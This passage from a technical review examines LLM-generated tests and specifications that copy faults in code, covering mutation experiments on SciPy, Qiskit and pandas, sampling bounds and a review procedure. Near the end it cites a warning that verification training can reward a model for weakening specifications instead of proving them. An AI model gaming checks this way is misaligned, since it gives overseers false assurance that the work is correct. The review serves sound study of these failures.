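The think-aloud results suggest that reviewers should also have to look for a failing example before they accept a specification. They tend to do this only when they already suspect a mistake. The extra step would take more time, and it would help with copied faults only if reviewers compared the example with the requirement instead of the code.

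Lahiri proposes plain-language explanations of formal properties, suggestions that show how confident the model is, and templates for common kinds of specification. He describes this area as largely unexplored. The experiments with comments and translated formulas give some reason to doubt that explanations alone will help. Lahiri also proposes ranking specifications by how many bugs they are likely to prevent, so that people review the most valuable ones first. This could make better use of reviewers' time, but evaluators would need to estimate a specification's value from something other than its agreement with the current code. Otherwise, a specification that precisely describes a fault could rank near the top.

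## Deciding what to accept as ground truth

An inferred specification can become the standard without anyone deciding that it is right. A tool generates a test, the test passes on the current code, and a developer merges it. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2023) warned that such tests can hinder later repairs. In October 2026, Charoosaei and colleagues reported how often this happens and how long the wrong tests last.

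### When developers accept every passing test

Charoosaei and colleagues simulated developers who submit a faulty change and accept whatever tests a model writes for it. They took 145 pull requests, which are changes proposed for a shared codebase, from the Python libraries SciPy (scientific computing), Qiskit (quantum computing) and pandas (data analysis). The experiment had five steps:

1. They made 60,780 mutants by altering the functions that each pull request had changed and other methods of the same classes.
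2. They discarded every mutant that the project's own tests detected, since developers wouldn't have merged it.
3. They kept a remaining mutant only if a model could write a test that passed on the original code and failed on the mutant. This removed mutants that behave just like the original.
4. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, the code from before the pull request and the faulty code from after it, and asked for a test of the changed lines. The model had up to six turns to make the test pass on the faulty code.
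5. They ran each of the 16,416 resulting tests on the faulty code and on the original.

| Result | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| enforces the fault (passes on faulty code, fails on correct code) | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| reveals the fault (fails on faulty code, passes on correct code) | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| weak (passes on both) | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| invalid (fails on both) | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

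A test that enforces a fault is a specification that copies the code. Such tests were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as tests that revealed the fault. In one SciPy example, the planted fault inverted a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call raised an error, and the model wrote a test that required the error. Between 37% and 57% of the enforcing tests expected an error, compared with 3% to 9% of the revealing tests. A reviewer with little time could therefore start with the generated tests that expect errors.

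The acceptance rule explains part of the imbalance, because a test that has to pass on faulty code can't reveal the fault. The table includes revealing tests only because the researchers kept tests that still failed after six turns, which an ordinary tool would have discarded. Among the tests that passed on the faulty code, the share that enforces the fault rises to 21% for SciPy, 11% for Qiskit and 29% for pandas.

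In *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs*, Mathews and Nagappan (2024) had already reported this in two tools they ran on 287 faulty student programs. CoverAgent, which discards failing tests, rejected 470 attempts that would have revealed a fault, and its final output included 171 test suites that enforced one. CoverUp, which tries to repair failing tests, rejected 400 attempts that would have revealed a fault, and its final output included 62 suites that enforced one. GitHub Copilot, which didn't run its tests, produced 194 suites that revealed a fault and 12 that enforced one. The comparison is rough, because the rejected attempts include several for the same program.

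Mathews and Nagappan also tried the two tools on an old bug in SymPy, a mathematics library. For over three years, SymPy had the wrong Morse code for the digit 1. Both tools discarded the tests that encoded a 1.

### How long the wrong tests last

Charoosaei and colleagues then carried each planted fault and the test that enforced it through up to 49 of the project's later pull requests. At the end, 83% to 91% of the tests still passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Most of the others stopped doing so because developers had rewritten the faulty lines. The developers' own tests later failed on the fault in 36% of the SciPy cases, but in only 6% of the Qiskit cases and 8% of the pandas cases.

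The high survival rate is unsurprising because a test normally keeps giving the same result until somebody changes it or the code it checks. The researchers also put the fault back at every step, so no user could report it and no developer could fix it. The result shows that most of these tests would still get in the way of a correct fix months later, but not how much longer real faults last because of them.

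In another experiment, the researchers let faults accumulate. At each pull request in the history, they added another fault and a test enforcing it where they could, until some versions contained more than 20 faults. At the end, generated tests still enforced 83% to 92% of the faults. The other faults changed a test's verdict on its own fault in at most 0.37% of checks, so wrong tests evidently don't expose one another. The researchers call this a deliberately adverse stress test. Real projects fix some faults along the way, so the experiment doesn't show how many wrong tests a real project would accumulate.

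The 8% to 17% figure applies only to code that contains a fault the existing tests have missed. If one pull request in ten had such a fault, and the model copied faults at the same rate, about 0.8% to 1.7% of all generated tests would enforce one. The faults were artificial, and the researchers kept only those that a model could detect, so they think the share of tests that revealed a fault is probably too high.

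They used a single small model, but some evidence suggests that larger ones have the same problem. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) compared several models and found that only 3.0% of the tests the models wrote from faulty code revealed the fault, which is close to the results for Claude Haiku 4.5. Reasoning models tended to write more fault-enforcing tests than the other models.

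### An acceptance procedure

The alternative is to decide explicitly what each specification may be used for. The procedure below combines findings from separate studies and is not a tested standard.

1. State the intended use.
2. Label each claim as observed or required, and name its source.
3. Run the paired test on a sample of faulty programs with known corrections.
4. Send disagreements to someone who can settle the intent.
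5. Check again when the code or the requirements change.

The intended use comes first because the same sentence can be acceptable for one purpose and harmful for another. Suppose the shop wants free delivery on orders of 50 or more, but its code charges for delivery on an order of exactly 50. "Delivery is free above 50" is useful to a programmer who wants to know what the old system does. If a coding agent builds the new system from that sentence, the new system will have the same fault.

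Some researchers already propose the more demanding use. In *AfterVibe*, Paltenghi and Chandra (2026) describe a tool at Meta that recovers a specification from a finished change and the developer's conversation with the coding assistant. They suggest that such specifications could replace code as the main thing people review and become the "source of record" from which an agent rebuilds the program.

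### Labelling claims with their sources

The labels "observed" and "required" work for contracts and tests as well as for documentation. Each label should include the evidence and the version of the code or document it came from. To choose between them, an evaluator can ask, as Mughal and Bilal do, what a person would cite to defend the verdict. If the only answer is "the program does that", the claim is observed. If the answer is "the model knew it", the evaluator has nothing to inspect until someone writes down the rule the model used and finds support for it.

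A claim should also have the same status as its source. If one model summarises the shop's function, a second turns the summary into a contract, and a third writes tests from the contract, every claim in the chain still has the status "observed", even though the tests may look as if they came from a written requirement. Only a source outside the code, or a decision by someone with authority, should change that status to "required".

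Tools can keep track of some of this automatically. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (2026) describes a tool that splits a written requirement into single statements, generates tests for each, and records which part of the specification belongs to which statement. When a check fails, the tool can trace it to the relevant requirement. But it takes the tests' expected results from a reference implementation. If that implementation were the shop's faulty function, the expected result of a test for "free from 50" would be that the customer pays. The label therefore has to cover the expected result as well as the requirement.

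A claim can also name the right source but misstate it. *claimcheck* (2026) gives the example of a requirement to sort a list, where the formal specification says only that the output must be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification. A model that has just read "sort a list" may assume that the specification also requires the output to keep the list's items. The *claimcheck* method therefore has a model translate the specification into plain English without seeing the requirement, so that the model doesn't add the missing condition before the translation is compared with the requirement.

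### How many cases to sample

If an evaluator runs 60 trials of the paired test, each on a different faulty function, and finds no copying, the true rate of copying could still be above zero. Medical researchers face the same problem when no patient in a small trial has a side effect. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives the exact upper limit for such cases.

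If the model copies a share q of faults, the chance of seeing no copying in n independent trials is (1 − q)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − q)^n = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 60 trials produce no copied fault, the upper limit on the true rate is 4.9%. If the true rate were any higher, the evaluator would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one copied fault. The shortcut 3/n, where n is the number of trials, gives 5%. For a limit of 10%, 5% or 1%, the evaluator needs 29, 59 or 299 trials respectively, all without a copied fault.

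One copied fault in 60 trials raises the limit to 7.7%, and two raise it to 10.1%. A tool that copied 8.4% of faults, the lowest rate in the table above, would have about a 0.5% chance of copying none in 60 trials. If the team changes its prompt after seeing a copied fault, it needs new cases, because it has fitted the prompt to the old ones.

The formula assumes independent trials, and related cases can weaken the result considerably. Charoosaei and colleagues classified 3,483 tests for SciPy, which would give a 95% interval of about 15.6% to 18.1% for the enforcing share if the tests were independent. But the tests came from only 45 pull requests, and results varied widely between pull requests. When the researchers allowed for this, the interval widened to 8.4% to 26.2%, about what 70 independent tests would give. Sixty faults from one module could likewise count as far fewer than 60 independent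 trials, so the evaluator should sample faults from different parts of the project and different programmers.

The limit also applies only to cases like those in the sample. If the sample comes from past bug fixes, the model may copy subtler faults more often.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. If reviewers do the checking and notice only 77% of copied faults, as students did in one of Honfi and Micskei's projects, finding none in 60 trials supports an upper limit of 6.3% on the rate of such faults, instead of 4.9%.

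### How much copying is tolerable

Lahiri argues that the rigour of a specification should depend on how reliable the software has to be. The same applies to the number of trials, and a rough calculation of costs can suggest a limit. Let f be the share of functions with a fault that nobody has noticed, q the share of those faults that the model copies, c the cost of relying on a copied fault, and k the cost of having someone check one function's specification against the intent. Using the specifications unchecked is cheaper on average when

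f × q × c < k

Suppose 5% of the functions are faulty and a check takes 10 minutes. The costs in this table are invented:

| Use | Cost of one copied fault | Highest tolerable q | Trials needed with no copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| reading aid | 1 hour | any | none |
| checks in a test suite | 10 hours | 33% | 8 |
| standard for generating new code | 100 hours | 3.3% | 89 |

A 10-minute check isn't worthwhile if the specification is used as a reading aid, because the average loss is only 3 minutes per function even if the model copies every fault. When the specification is the standard for new code, 60 trials in which the model copies no faults are not enough, because the upper confidence limit on the copying rate is still 4.9%.

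The calculation is incomplete because nobody knows exactly how many unnoticed faults a program has, and the check itself may miss some. An average is also a poor guide when a few faults could do serious harm, such as injuring someone or exposing customers' data. If a function could cause such harm, a person should check every required claim about it, whatever the sample shows.

### When the specification and the code disagree

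A disagreement between the specification and the code is the most useful result an evaluator can get, because it may reveal a fault. The evaluator should not assume that either one is correct. In *iComment*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2007) compared comments with code in Linux, Mozilla, Wine and Apache and found 60 inconsistencies, which they classified as 33 bugs in the code and 27 bad comments. By the time of publication, the projects' developers had confirmed 19 of the inconsistencies, including 12 of the bugs. Always trusting the code would have been wrong in more than half of the 60 cases.

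The question should go to whoever is responsible for the rule. For the shop, that is probably the manager who made the delivery offer, since the programmer may only know what the code does. The message can be short: "We currently charge for delivery on an order of exactly 50. Is that what you want?"

In *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a system that generates tests that pass on the previous version of a program and fail on a proposed change. They put this kind of question to 41 engineers, in a short message asking whether the changed behaviour was intended. Eight of the changes were real faults, four of which would have caused serious failures. When a change was intended, the engineer could dismiss the question within a few minutes.

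The wording of a question affected how long engineers took to answer it. They could quickly say whether an expression should now be false instead of true, but took much longer to judge a change in the order of items in a large data structure. Becker and colleagues therefore accept more false alarms for questions that are easy to dismiss. They also filtered the candidates before contacting anyone, and model judges reduced human review by about 70%. The method can't find a fault that was already in the previous version, but the same kind of question would work for a conflict between a specification and old code.

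The answer determines what should change:

| Decision | Action |
|---|---|
| the code is wrong | fix the code and keep the claim as required |
| the specification is wrong | correct the claim and cite the decision |
| either behaviour is acceptable | loosen the specification so that it permits both |
| nobody can say | mark the intent as undetermined and don't use the claim as a standard |

In every case, the team should keep the original claim, the input that exposed the conflict, and the name of the person who decided.

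### Why regenerating until it passes destroys the evidence

Many tools resolve a disagreement by asking the model for another specification. Suppose a model reads the shop's faulty function and its documentation, and writes "free from 50" in 70% of attempts and "free above 50" in the other 30%. If the tool accepts the first specification that passes on the code, the chance that it has accepted the code-copying one within m independent attempts is

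1 − 0.7^m

This is 30% for one attempt, 83% for five and 97% for ten. It rises even if the model gets no feedback and has no tendency to prefer the fault, because the acceptance rule selects the wrong version.

The rejected attempts were the evidence of a problem. In ten attempts without the rule, about seven would have disagreed with the code about the same order, which is a good reason to ask the shop. Once the tool discards them, the only specification left agrees with the code and looks just like one written for a shop that really does charge at 50.

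Feedback makes the selection faster. When a circuit rebuilt from its description differs from the original, the prompt in *SpecLoop* gives the model three explanations to choose from: the description is wrong, the description is ambiguous, or the model that rebuilt the circuit made a mistake. The list doesn't include a fault in the original circuit, so a model that follows the instructions can't report one.

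AfterVibe has better evidence of intent because it uses the developer's requests as well as the code. A second agent writes the program again from the recovered specification alone, and a set of checks compares the result with the original. If the new program fails a check, a model uses both programs to revise the specification. After up to three rounds, the average score rose from 5.06 to 5.74 out of 6.

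But the score measures how well the specification reproduces the accepted change. The researchers included a session only if the original code passed the checks, so a check that correctly exposed a fault in that code would have removed the session from the study. They examined the nine sessions that failed and attributed every failure to problems with the tests or the grading. A version of AfterVibe that kept more implementation detail also scored higher than the standard version before any rewriting (5.55 against 5.06). It copied 63% of the change's distinctive code terms, compared with 39% for the standard version, and Paltenghi and Chandra attribute much of its advantage to this copying.

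Agreement between several regenerated programs isn't reliable evidence either. Two programs written from the same specification were nearly as similar to each other when both failed the checks as when both passed.

The same selection can happen during training. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) warns that a model can make verification easier by weakening the specification instead of finding a better proof. Training that rewards only successful verification would therefore encourage the model to weaken specifications.

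Regeneration is still useful for correcting syntax and for improving a claim that everyone treats as observed. The tool should change the meaning of a required claim only if it can cite a source outside the code. Otherwise, it should report the conflict and stop.

### Checking again after a change

Labels show which claims need rechecking after a change. If the code changes, the observed claims about that code may be out of date, while the required ones still apply. If a requirement changes, every claim that cites it needs checking, even if the code is the same. A new model or prompt requires a new sample, because the earlier trials tested a different tool.

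Regenerating the tests after a change may not be enough. *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026) examined this with 22,374 variants of existing programs. According to Charoosaei and colleagues, its main finding was that many tests generated for a changed program still matched the original behaviour.

The labels also help when a correct fix makes a generated test fail. If the test is labelled "observed in version 12, no requirement found", the programmer knows that it only recorded what the old code did. Instead of undoing the fix, they can update the test once the shop confirms the rule.
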